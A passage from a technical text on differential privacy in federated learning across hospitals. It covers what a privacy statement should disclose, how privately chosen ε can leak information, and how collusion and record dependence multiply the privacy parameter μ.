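| Who adds the noise, and how many parties may collude | Each of four hospitals adds a quarter of the variance, and none colludes | Three hospitals collude against the fourth | 0.16 |
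| Which messages and rounds the accounting covers | It covers every update and model from all 100 rounds | It covers only one round | 0.68 |
| Which records may depend on one another | All records are independent | Ten relatives always join together | 0.68 |

The statement about messages must also list any random choices assumed secret in the accounting, such as which records a hospital used in each round. The statement about dependence can be modest; for example, a hospital could say that its guarantee covers households of up to five people but does not hide what kinds of patients it treats. With μ = 0.2 for each person, the advantage against such a household is at most 0.38.

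If clients choose their own ε, the federation must also say whether it keeps their choices secret. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) points out that people with unusual data may ask for more privacy, so the request itself can reveal something about their data. For example, an HIV clinic that demands a much smaller ε than the other hospitals might reveal what it treats. The usual definition of differential privacy with individually chosen ε does not cover this leak, because it compares datasets in which a person's data change but the requested ε stays the same.

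When several assumptions are false, their effects on μ multiply. Suppose three of four hospitals collude to learn which of two three-person families the fourth hospital treated. Replacing records instead of adding them doubles μ, the collusion doubles it again, and the family size of three triples it. This raises μ from the published 0.2 to 2.4, and the limit on the attacker's advantage from 0.08 to 0.77.
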